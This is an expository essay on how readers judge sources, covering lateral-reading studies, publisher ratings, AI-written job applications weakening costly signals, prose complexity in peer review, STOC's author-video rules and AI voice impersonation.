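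Contradictions seem to draw the most attention to sources when the sources can help explain them. Gottschling, Kammerer and Gerjets (2019), in *Readers’ Processing and Use of Source Information*, tracked the eyes of 76 people as they read conflicting claims by two scientists about nanotechnology. For some readers, one scientist appeared more trustworthy than the other. These readers looked at the information about the scientists for longer than readers who saw no such difference, although both groups read the same conflicting claims. They were also more likely to attribute the disagreement to the scientists' motives, and they sided more with the trustworthy one. An experiment that Bråten and colleagues describe may have found no effect because all its sources were doctors, so knowing the source did not help explain the inconsistencies in the texts.

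By the same reasoning, a claim that conflicts with what readers already believe should also prompt them to check the source. In the first test of this idea, students read stories containing implausible claims, such as astronauts saying that their space station had a bowling alley and a Jacuzzi. The students remembered the sources of these claims no better than those of ordinary ones. Bråten and colleagues suspect that the claims were so absurd that readers could reject them without considering the source.

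They therefore chose a question that people can reasonably disagree about. They gave 71 Norwegian business students a text concluding either that mobile phones pose serious health risks or that they are perfectly safe. Students who thought phones were dangerous remembered more about the source if the text called phones safe, but students who thought phones were safe showed no such effect when the text called them dangerous. This supports the idea in only one direction, and the sample was small.

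These results fit Bromme's view that people look at the source mainly when a claim clashes with what they believe. A false claim that fits a reader's beliefs doesn't prompt her to check the source, though that is when she most needs to. Training is meant to make checking a habit, whether or not a claim surprises the reader.

### Lateral reading

The best-known habit comes from professional fact checkers. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten historians, ten fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students mostly read vertically, which means that they stayed on the site and studied its text, logo, domain name and "About" page. The fact checkers read laterally. They left almost at once and opened new browser tabs to find out what others said about the site. The method goes roughly as follows:

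1. Look at the page just long enough to see who publishes it, then leave.
2. Search for the publisher's name in a new tab, and look over the results before opening any of them.
3. Find out from other sources who runs the publisher, who pays for it and what its record is.
4. Go back to the page only if the publisher passes, and read it with those facts in mind.

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying by two American organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body for paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has perhaps 200 to 500 members. The College's article advised schools not to single out any group of pupils as especially at risk of bullying. Readers would have to know that gay pupils are bullied more often than others to see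 what that advice leaves out. The page looked professional, with an official-looking logo and the motto "Best for Children".

One fact checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing its name into Google. He opened the Wikipedia entry, which described a socially conservative association founded in protest against the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. The entry linked to a *Boston Globe* story and to reports by two civil rights organisations that criticised the association. An ordinary reader could have stopped there, but his task was to evaluate the article, so he returned to it after a minute and twenty seconds, knowing what to look for.

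The researchers gave each participant two points for a correct and specific description of an organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one.

| | The College | The Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every fact checker considered the Academy more reliable. Many historians thought both sites were reliable, and most of the students preferred the College.

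The documents in the 1991 study came with correct attributions, and the historians' skill lay in drawing conclusions from them. This may explain why historians did so badly at judging sources online, where publishers write their own attributions. A publisher chooses its logo, motto and "About" page, but has far less control over what newspapers and rivals write about it.

Lateral reading has limits that the scores don't measure. Participants earned points for describing the organisations, which fact checkers do for a living, but a disreputable organisation may still be right about a particular question. The method also relies on the people who wrote the pages a reader finds in the other tabs. A reader who shares the College's views could dismiss the two civil rights organisations as its opponents, though the difference in membership would be harder to dismiss.

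In *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Godel and colleagues (2021) asked 3,006 Americans to judge popular news articles less than 48 hours after publication, and encouraged about half of them to look for more information online. Searching raised the share who rated true articles as true by 7.1 percentage points, but it also raised the share who rated false or misleading articles as true by 5.9 points, from about 30 to 36 per cent. The share who correctly called those articles false hardly changed, so searching must mostly have persuaded people who would otherwise have said they couldn't tell.

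The researchers suggest that a search for a new false story mainly turns up other unreliable sites repeating it, because fact checkers haven't checked it yet. If so, searching for the publisher should be safer, since the publisher usually has a record older than the story. The experiment didn't compare the two kinds of search, so this is a guess, but teachers should at least be careful about telling readers to "look it up".

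### What training achieves

Young people seldom check sources well without help. In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave 3,446 American high-school students six tasks and a live internet connection, and the students struggled. In a field study, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) trained teachers in an urban school district to give six one-hour lessons in lateral reading over three months. Students in these classes improved significantly at judging the credibility of online content, compared with students in similar classes without the lessons.

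Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of training in checking sources, with 17,120 participants. They sorted the courses into four approaches. Historical thinking teaches pupils to consider a document's author and context and to compare it with other documents. Sourcing concentrates on who wrote a document, when and why. Multiple document literacy teaches pupils to combine texts that disagree while keeping track of who said what. The fourth approach is lateral reading. The effects below are in standard deviations (g).

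| Approach | Studies | Average effect | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | 14 | 0.55 | −0.34 to 1.44 |
| Historical thinking | 7 | 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.82 |
| Sourcing | 23 | 0.41 | −0.30 to 1.11 |
| Multiple document literacy | 20 | 0.35 | −0.47 to 1.16 |
| All | 64 | 0.42 | −0.33 to 1.17 |

An effect of 0.42 means that the average trained reader does better than about 66 per cent of untrained readers. Fendt and colleagues can be fairly sure of this average, which has a confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.49, but a teacher planning one course won't necessarily get it. The prediction interval is the range that should contain a new study's effect 95 times out of 100. At its lower end, the teacher's average pupil would do better than only 37 per cent of untaught pupils, and at its upper end, better than 88 per cent. If effects follow a bell curve, about one in eight would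 be negative.

Some of that spread comes from differences between tests within the same study, so not all of it reflects the quality of the courses. Running the course still makes sense, but the teacher has little reason to assume that it has worked. She should test her pupils on websites they have not seen before, and ideally compare their results with those of a class that has not yet taken the course.

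Lateral reading did best on average, but its lead is uncertain. Its difference from the other three approaches combined had a p value of 0.093, which is significant only because Fendt and colleagues set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. None of the other approaches had a wider prediction interval. A cautious teacher might prefer historical thinking because the lower end of its interval is just above zero, though an interval based on seven studies is also uncertain.

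Training improved people's knowledge about sources by 0.52 and their searching by 0.51, but their judgements of credibility by only 0.29. So it did more to teach people how to check sources than to help them reach the right verdict, which is the purpose of checking.

The true average may also be somewhat lower than 0.42, since one correction for missing studies reduces it to 0.36. Fendt and colleagues consider publication bias unlikely, but one of their own tests gives some reason to doubt that. About 51 per cent of the reported effects were statistically significant, compared with an estimated 16 per cent of all the effects researchers had looked for. A gap like that usually means that some disappointing results were not published.

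### Showing the publisher's name

Training takes time and can help only people who take a course. Displaying the publisher more prominently would be much easier and would reach everyone. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, tested this on 562 Americans, who saw 24 published headlines, half of them true, laid out as Facebook posts. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw the publisher's web address in small grey type, as on Facebook at the time, and some saw a large banner with the publisher's logo.

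The publisher's name did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the headlines were or whether they would share them. A second experiment with 1,845 people compared the grey type with the banner and again found no difference.

This seems to contradict Hovland and Weiss's results, but they put different names on the same article, so readers learned something from the name that they couldn't get from the text. Real headlines appear under the names of the outlets that published them. Dias and colleagues asked one group of people how much they trusted each outlet, and another group how accurate its headline seemed without seeing the outlet. The two ratings correlated at 0.73. In a broader set of 600 headlines from 60 outlets, the correlation was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. Distrusted outlets mostly publish headlines that already look dubious, so seeing the outlet's name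 adds little to what readers can judge from the headline.

If this explanation is right, naming the publisher should affect belief when its reputation doesn't match the headline's plausibility. A further experiment with 2,007 people found this effect. Naming a distrusted outlet lowered belief in its plausible headlines, and naming a mainstream outlet raised belief in its implausible ones. The name hardly affected belief in distrusted outlets' implausible headlines or mainstream outlets' plausible ones.

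Dias and colleagues then checked the 120 headlines from distrusted outlets that people had found plausible. They found 65 entirely true and 34 that contained some falsehood, and could not classify the other 21. Naming the outlet would therefore have lowered belief in more true headlines than false ones, so they warn that emphasising publishers could backfire.

I think this warning is too strong. Only about two thirds of the headlines that could be settled were true, so readers who were 80 per cent sure of such headlines would be too confident. If a publisher's name lowered their confidence to 66 per cent, their beliefs would be more accurate on average, even though most of the headlines affected were true. The name would do harm if it led them to reject the headlines altogether.

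In their study of fresh news, Aslett and colleagues also tested whether seeing an article's source changed belief in it. They showed 7,274 people either the headline and opening of an article or its full text, with or without the source. When people had the full text, seeing the source raised the share who believed mainstream articles by 4.3 points and lowered the share who believed articles from low-quality sites by 7 points. When they had only the headline and opening, seeing the source lowered belief in the low-quality articles by 6 points but had no clear effect on belief in the mainstream ones.

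These are larger effects than Dias and colleagues found. However, people who were given the source saw the article on its own website, so some of the effect may come from the site's design. The source also did less for accuracy than for belief. The study's figures imply that people's verdicts matched those of professional fact checkers about this often:

| | Headline and opening | Full text |
|---|---|---|
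| Source hidden | 51% | 60% |
| Source shown | 54% | 59% |

Knowing the source helped people judge an article's accuracy a little when they had not read it. When they had read it, knowing the source changed which articles they believed but did not make them right more often. One likely reason is that low-quality sites also publish true stories, so readers who distrust a site correct some mistakes but make new ones.

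### Rating publishers

Many readers don't recognise the names of small or obscure sites, so they may learn nothing from a name alone. NewsGuard, a browser extension released in 2018, also shows them a rating. Its journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Sites with 60 or more get a green shield beside their links in search results and social media feeds, and sites below 60 get a red one. Users can click the shield to read the reasons for the score.

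*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) describes a field trial run in the early summer of 2020. The researchers offered a random selection of Americans an incentive to install the extension for three to four weeks, and 80 per cent of them still had it running at the end. They surveyed 3,337 people and, with permission, recorded the browsing of 968.

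On average, the shields didn't change which news sites people visited, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed false claims then circulating about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects.

The shields had little to correct, because more than 65 per cent of the people whose browsing was recorded had not visited any unreliable sites in the weeks before the trial. Most also spent only a few seconds a day looking at search results, where they could have compared the shields of several sites. Among the tenth of participants who had read the least reliable news, the average score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4 per cent during the trial and by 8.6 per cent in the two weeks after the free shields stopped working. NewsGuard, which sells the ratings, emphasises this result in its account of the trial. This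 result deserves some caution, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and it covered fewer than 100 of the 968 participants.

The experiments on names and the trial of ratings point to the same explanation, that a label is useful to the extent that it adds to what readers can gather from the content or already know about the site. Suppose a red shield has a likelihood ratio of one third. A reader who gave a headline a 10 per cent chance of being true should now give it about 4 per cent, a drop too small for most surveys to detect. If she gave it 70 per cent, she should now give it 44 per cent. If she sees only green shields on sites she already trusts, she has no reason to change her estimates.

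So labels can be worth having even though their average effect is close to zero. They matter in a minority of cases, when a well-written falsehood comes from a site with a bad record or a strange but true report comes from a careful site. Trials that average over everyone's reading are poorly suited to detecting these benefits. The people who would benefit most are also hard to reach, because they are few and may be the least inclined to install a rating tool without an incentive.

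### Who rates the raters

One objection to ratings is that a reader who didn't know whether to trust a news site now has to decide whether to trust NewsGuard.

Ratings shift the question of trust from the site to the rater, but they also make it easier to answer. NewsGuard had rated more than 5,000 sites by the time of the trial, far more than a reader could investigate alone, but she can test one rater by looking up sites she knows well and seeing whether the ratings and the reasons make sense. The nine criteria are public, and she can check several of them herself in a minute, such as whether a site names its writers and labels its advertising. A dishonest site can satisfy these criteria most easily, so she should give more weight to its record of false stories, although there she depends more on the raters' judgement.

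A reader can also compare one rater with another. Aslett and colleagues report that NewsGuard rated 88 per cent of the sites on an academic list of fake-news publishers as unreliable, and 99 per cent of the sites on a separate list of mainstream outlets as reliable. This agreement is reassuring about the extremes, but less so about the sites in between, where a score of 59 gets a red shield and a score of 61 a green one. It is also weak evidence of accuracy if the people who compiled the lists shared NewsGuard's assumptions about what respectable journalism looks like.

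Partisans pose a harder problem because they would test a rater on the newspapers they know best. Ann trusts the *Herald* and Ben trusts the *Courier*, so each would be put off by a low score for their own paper. If one of the papers deserved a low score, an accurate rater could lose the user who trusted it and most needed the correction. Publishing the reasons for each score lets that reader check them, for example by looking up a named story that the paper got wrong and never corrected.

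## What happens to signals of quality when good writing costs nothing

NewsGuard rates publishers, but most people whose writing others have to judge have no rating. An employer may know none of sixty job applicants, and an editor may never have heard of the people who sent her a manuscript. Both have traditionally judged the writer partly by the quality of the writing. Polish is a surface feature, but it used to take effort, and someone who is careful with a letter may well be careful in the job. Large language models, the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT, now produce polished text on almost any subject in seconds.

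### Costly signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an action can reveal a person's ability even if it achieves nothing else. His main example was education. If able students find a degree easier to complete, employers can reasonably prefer graduates, even for jobs that don't use what the graduates learned. The degree is then a costly signal, a sign of quality that is informative because people without that quality find it harder to produce.

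A letter tailored to a particular job can work the same way. Suppose getting the job is worth 100 to any applicant, and the time and trouble of writing the letter is a burden of 40 to a skilled worker and 120 to an unskilled one. If the employer hires people who send tailored letters, a skilled worker gains 60 by writing one and an unskilled worker loses 20. Only the skilled write them, so the employer is right to go by the letters. Now suppose an AI tool cuts the burden to 1 for both. Everyone sends a tailored letter. If 30 per cent of all applicants are skilled, so are 30 per cent of the senders, and the letters no longer help the employer do better than this base rate.

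The letter was informative because it cost the two workers different amounts. If it cost both of them 90, both would write it and the employer would learn nothing. The signal fails well before writing becomes free, because the unskilled worker gains from writing the letter once it costs him less than 100.

In practice, a new tool spreads gradually. Suppose all skilled workers write tailored letters, and a growing share of unskilled workers use AI to do the same.

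| Unskilled workers who send a tailored letter | Likelihood ratio of a tailored letter | Chance that its writer is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | 100% |
| 10% | 10 | 81% |
| 25% | 4 | 63% |
| 50% | 2 | 46% |
| 100% | 1 | 30% |

The skilled workers in this table write as they did before, but their letters lose value because unskilled workers use the tool. A skilled worker can't fix this by writing every word herself, since the employer can't tell that she did. She can't stop sending letters either. As long as some unskilled workers don't use the tool, they are the only applicants who send no letter, so a missing letter still counts against an applicant.

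### Proposals on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether real applications worked like this. They studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers around the world apply with a price and a short written proposal. They analysed about 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. An AI model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they engaged with the job post, and click records showed how long each freelancer took between opening the post and applying.

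Before ChatGPT came out, freelancers spent an average of a minute and a half writing a proposal for a programming job. A text written that fast can hardly demonstrate programming skill, but employers still valued proposals tailored to the job. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $150. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because tailoring reflected effort they couldn't observe directly. Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more, and they were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star review.

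In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Proposals written with this tool later averaged 11.9 on the researchers' scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, a standard deviation of tailoring was worth only $15, and a high score no longer predicted a five-star review, although time spent on the proposal still did. But among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower, perhaps because freelancers who edited the text removed some of what it repeated from the job post.

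The scores varied more with AI than before, and employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one. But they could no longer learn much from that difference about the person who sent the proposal.

### A simulated market and an actual rollout

These comparisons over time combine the effect of losing the signal with AI's other effects on programming work. To isolate the first effect, Galdin and Silbert built a model in which more capable workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, and fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market without proposals, so that employers could choose only by price and visible traits such as a worker's country and reputation on the site.

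In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Visible traits were a poor substitute, accounting for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to need higher pay to take a job, so they were hired less often once freelancers competed mainly on price. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired less able workers but paid them less.

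The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, because it removes the signal completely, while in the real market the signal kept more than half of its dollar value into 2024. The researchers also inferred ability indirectly, from workers' bids and the effort they put into their proposals, so some of the "top fifth" may be diligent applicants rather than able workers.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) instead studied what happened when the letter-writing tool was introduced. They used 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Only members on the more expensive plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with members who couldn't. Using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard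 deviations. Freelancers who had previously sent generic letters benefited most from access, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.

After the rollout, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that an employer starts with an applicant) fell by 52 per cent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks fell by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT directly. But based on the table of skilled and unskilled workers, we would expect the link to weaken for their letters too if employers can't reliably tell the letters apart.

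Employers who had hired on the site before reduced their reliance on tailoring by about half, compared with just over a quarter for those who hadn't. Experienced employers may have noticed sooner that well-tailored letters had become common. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises her past work and reviews, grew by 22 per cent, but the link between that score and final offers barely changed.

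Because both studies use the same site, it is easy to run their results together. They answer different questions:

| | Galdin and Silbert's simulation | Cui and colleagues' rollout |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Proposals stop carrying any information | Some freelancers get an AI writing tool |
| Hiring of the most able fifth | 19% less often | Not measured |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | 14% more often | Not measured |
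| Share of jobs filled | 1.5% lower | No measurable change |
| Average wages | 5% lower | No measurable change |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the damage in the simulation comes from employers hiring the wrong people, which can happen while the number of hires stays the same. After the tool's release, freelancers used it for only 17 per cent of their letters, and employers could also rely on reputation scores. Cui and colleagues found that employers and freelancers completed jobs at about the same rate as before, which is some evidence against a sharp fall in the quality of the people hired. But they observed only the first five months, and they warn that first-time job seekers and university applicants may have no comparable record.

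### Letters that recruiters grade

Researchers could not control who used AI on Freelancer.com, but Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues controlled it in the two experiments of *Labor market signals* (2026). For the first, they recruited 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities, focusing on those in the last semester of their degree who were already looking for a job. Each had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and only a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the relevant company then graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

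Application letters by students with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than those by students without it, though the difference was only marginally significant in such a small sample. Weaker letters improved most. But recruiters were not clearly more willing to interview the students with ChatGPT, because the improvement was mainly in the opening and closing paragraphs. Recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. Almost three quarters of the students in the ChatGPT group asked it for text about their motivation, but this did not significantly affect how recruiters rated that section. ChatGPT cut language errors by more than a third, but it also used longer words, which may be why recruiters found the letters no clearer overall.

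This suggests that some parts of a letter are harder to fake than others. Anyone can praise a company's commitment to innovation, but applicants need facts from their own lives to explain convincingly why they want to work there. However, the students had ChatGPT 3.5, which was already behind the best models in spring 2024. A current model might do much better if the student answered its questions first.

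In the second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five letters from a set of twelve. Students had written half of the twelve with access to ChatGPT. Recruiters who tried to identify those letters were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Recruiters who were told which letters they were didn't mark them down, but gave the other letters higher marks than recruiters who knew only that some students had used ChatGPT. The difference was clearest for the best letters, and the recruiters who knew which letters were which were also more willing to interview the writers of those letters.

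So a well-written letter still impressed recruiters when they knew that the applicant had done the work. The experimenters could assure them of this because they had controlled the students' computers. An ordinary applicant can only say that she didn't use AI, and applicants who did use it can say the same. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the set contained only two top-ranked letters by students without ChatGPT.

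### Complex prose in scientific papers

Editors and reviewers have more text to go on than recruiters do, but the quality of the prose has influenced them too. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether good prose is still a sign of good research. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before or without formal publication, from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those earlier abstracts.

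They measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch reading ease score, turned upside down. The score depends only on the length of sentences and words:

Reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and a lower score means harder prose. If an author replaces ten one-syllable words in a 100-word abstract with three-syllable ones, such as "use" with "utilise", the score drops by about 17 points, even though the research stays the same. Lower scores may once have gone along with scientific merit, if authors who knew their subject well also tended to write elaborately about it, though nobody would choose the score as a measure of merit.

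The researchers used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality for preprints posted since 2023. Papers in more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. This reversal appeared in all three of the online archives they studied, with other measures of complexity, and when they looked at promotional language instead.

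Publication takes time, so many sound preprints from 2024 would not have reached a journal by June. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that makes its reviews public. Reviewers' scores again rose with complexity in papers written without AI and fell with complexity in AI-assisted ones.

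Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because authors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed in other ways. Their method covers only abstracts and probably misses AI text that authors have heavily revised. If so, the papers it flags come disproportionately from authors who left the AI's wording alone, and the most complex of those may come from the least careful authors. Among AI users, complex language might then be a sign of carelessness rather than a way of hiding it. The tool on Freelancer.com produced a similar result, with the proposals that people had worked on longest scoring lowest for tailoring.

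Another possibility is that the reviewers had begun to distrust elaborate prose and marked down papers that sounded like AI, whatever the quality of the research.

### Whether the reviewers changed or the papers did

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, tried to separate changes in the reviewers from changes in the papers. The study covers 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025, with 124,615 human reviews. Most of these papers also had AI reviews, all generated in early 2025 by one family of models with one prompt. The AI's judgement might be poor, but it was the same for papers from 2018 and 2025. If changes in the papers had weakened the link between long words and good scores, the AI scores should show a weaker link too.

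Zheng counted long words that are not technical terms, since technical terms mostly reflect a paper's topic. In 2018, human reviewers scored a paper 0.142 standard deviations higher when its abstract was one standard deviation above average on this measure. By 2025 the difference was −0.015, or roughly zero. For the AI reviewer, the difference was 0.080 in 2018 and 0.082 in 2025. The same analysis of forty random lists of ordinary words found no comparable divergence. Human reviewers still rewarded varied sentence lengths, so they hadn't simply stopped responding to style.

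The human figure declined unevenly. It had already dropped to 0.018 in 2020, before AI prose was widely available, and then climbed back to 0.080 in 2022. It was low again in 2023, even though those papers were written before ChatGPT came out. Zheng takes this to mean that the reviewers changed before the papers did, but it could also mean that something other than AI had begun to lower the figure. The study covers one conference, and it measures words in the abstracts, while the AI reviewer read whole papers.

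Zheng's result is consistent with that of Kusumegi and colleagues, though the two studies use different measures. If reviewers reward complex prose in some papers and penalise it in others, the average effect across all papers can be close to zero. Zheng's study makes it more likely that reviewers' standards changed, but it can't show whether their scores became more accurate. Reviewers who ignore complex prose avoid being misled by it, but they still need a better way to judge the research.

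Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI "reviewer agents" might help by checking claims and methods. That could work for specific checks, but an AI that imitates past human scores may keep rewarding elaborate prose after people have stopped. The AI reviewer in Zheng's study did this, even though its overall scores agreed with the human ones about as well as two human reviewers usually agree with each other, so an editor who checked only that agreement would miss the problem. In the Tilburg experiment, ChatGPT also gave higher grades to the letters it had helped to write, without being told which they were.

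### Falling back on records

When readers can learn less about an author from a letter or a paper's style, they have reason to look at the author's record instead. Employers on Freelancer.com did so when they chose whom to contact. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors, too, will rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions.

A track record is harder to fake than a letter because other people help to produce it. A freelancer can generate a letter in seconds, but to get fifty good reviews she has to satisfy fifty employers or arrange fake ones. But a newcomer has no reviews, however good she is. Galdin and Silbert report that 71 per cent of the freelancers in their data from before ChatGPT had not yet won a job on the site, compared with 84 per cent in their data from afterwards.

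When one signal loses its value, the others matter more, even if they are no more informative than before. Suppose again that 30 per cent of applicants are skilled. A tailored letter has a likelihood ratio of 10 and a set of good reviews has a ratio of 4. A newcomer with only a tailored letter has an 81 per cent chance of being skilled, while an established worker with both has a 94 per cent chance. If the letter becomes worthless, the newcomer's chance drops to 30 per cent and the established worker's to 63, so the gap between them grows from 13 points to 33.

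An employer who then chooses the established worker is acting sensibly, but the newcomer never gets the first job that would start her record. In science, relying on track records would add to the advantage that prestige already gives well-known authors. It would also undo one of AI's benefits. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that after adopting AI, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43 and 89 per cent more papers, depending on the archive. For researchers with European names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24 to 46 per cent. Elaborate English had always partly signalled that the writer grew up with the language, which has no bearing on the quality of an experiment.

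Some institutions have begun to base rules on authors' publication records. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* allow researchers to put their names on up to 25 submissions to this computer vision conference, but on only one where no author has previously had a paper accepted at a suitable venue. The rule concerns who is qualified to review other submissions, not the quality of newcomers' work, but it still restricts them.

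Track records can lose value too. If AI helps researchers post more papers, a long list of papers becomes weaker evidence of ability, just as a tailored letter did. A list of jobs that customers were happy with should lose less value, at least while customers write the reviews themselves.

Employers can also test applicants directly. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. A trial gives a newcomer the same chance as anyone else and lets the employer judge actual work instead of guessing about the worker. But an employer can't run sixty trials for a $150 job, so she still needs a cheap way to choose whom to test.

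### A conference asks authors to explain their work

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have tried to create a new signal. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, from the committee that selects papers for the 2027 conference, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee expected many more submissions, including many more mediocre ones, and worried that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

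The main rules, which the committee describes as experiments, are these:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names and are open to the public.
- Each submission needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI, but they should say how.

The video comes closest to what Spence described, because AI has made papers easier to write, but explaining a proof still takes more work for someone who doesn't already understand it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author is visible and explains the main ideas, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Someone who understands her proof can record this in an afternoon with no special equipment. Someone who got the proof from an AI model has to learn it first, or risk giving a talk that shows experts she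 doesn't understand it.

The other rules are less selective deterrents. Established researchers risk more of their reputation on a weak public paper, so naming authors deters them more than unknown researchers. Naming authors also lets prestige sway reviewers, which anonymous review is meant to prevent. The limit of five makes prolific authors choose their best work but doesn't affect someone with one bad paper. The committee also chose these rules because names make conflicts of interest easier to avoid and reviewers can put a public paper into an AI tool without breaching confidentiality.

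Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite the rules, from about 800 in each of the previous two years to 1,665 on this year's public list. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600. There might have been more without the rules, since the committee notes that ICLR went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. Decisions are due on 1 February 2027, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*, so nobody yet knows whether the videos help reviewers choose better papers.

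An author could still cheat by memorising an AI-written explanation, since the instructions allow AI to help with slides and with organising the talk. Reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question, although the committee was partly worried about questions at the conference. A live conversation would be a harder test, but a 20-minute one for every submission would take 555 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, so the signal depends partly on authors not knowing whether anyone will.

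A good talk shows that an author understands a paper, but not that the paper is right. The committee says that it is mainly evaluating the paper, but the video instructions allow reviewers to reject a submission for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This can make sense for a conference, which has to fill a programme with speakers. A journal that only wants to publish true theorems would have less reason to do the same.

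The video may also bring back a disadvantage that AI had reduced for people who write in a second language. STOC tells reviewers to ignore production quality, but it does not mention accents or hesitant English. A researcher who understands her proof may still explain it badly in a language she rarely speaks, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that she doesn't understand it.

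## False authorship and proof of origin

A reviewer who watches a STOC video assumes that the person explaining the proof is the author named on the paper. Everyone who judges a claim by its source makes a similar assumption, and AI has made it easier to exploit. An impostor can copy a minister's voice, and someone using a made-up name can send an editor a fluent article that quotes people who don't exist.

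Trust in a source can fail in four ways. Someone may impersonate a real person, invent an expert, or run many accounts that pose as independent people. People may also dismiss a genuine record as a fake. The first three lead people to believe too much and the fourth leads them to believe too little, so warning people about fakes can help with some of these problems and make the last one worse.

### How impostors dilute trust

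Suppose a source is right 95 per cent of the time, its impostors are right 20 per cent of the time, and a reader can't tell their messages apart. If g is the share of messages under the source's name that are genuine, the chance that any one of them is right is:

Chance that a message is right = 0.95g + 0.20(1 − g)

| Genuine share of messages | Chance that a message is right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
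| 99% | 94% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 65% |

The source is equally reliable in the first and last rows. A claim under its name is weaker evidence in the last row only because other people also use the name, much as skilled applicants' letters became weaker evidence of skill when unskilled applicants began to use AI.

A few impostors have little effect on the average reliability of messages sent under a person's name, but they can account for most of the unusual ones. Suppose 99 per cent of the messages under a minister's name are genuine. One in a thousand of the genuine messages asks the recipient to move the conversation to a private messaging app, while half of the fake ones do. Only about 17 per cent of these requests come from the minister, and a message that contains one has a 32 per cent chance of being right. The recipient can keep trusting the minister's routine messages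 and check the unusual ones, for example by calling a number she already had.

### A cloned voice and an invented journalist

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two.

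The display name looked like an official address, but users can type anything as their display name. A familiar voice used to be better evidence, because few people could imitate one well enough to fool someone who knew the speaker. Fortune (2025) reported that the department sent its warning to all embassies and consulates. The warning was sensible, but it also gave diplomats a reason to hesitate over a real message from Rubio.

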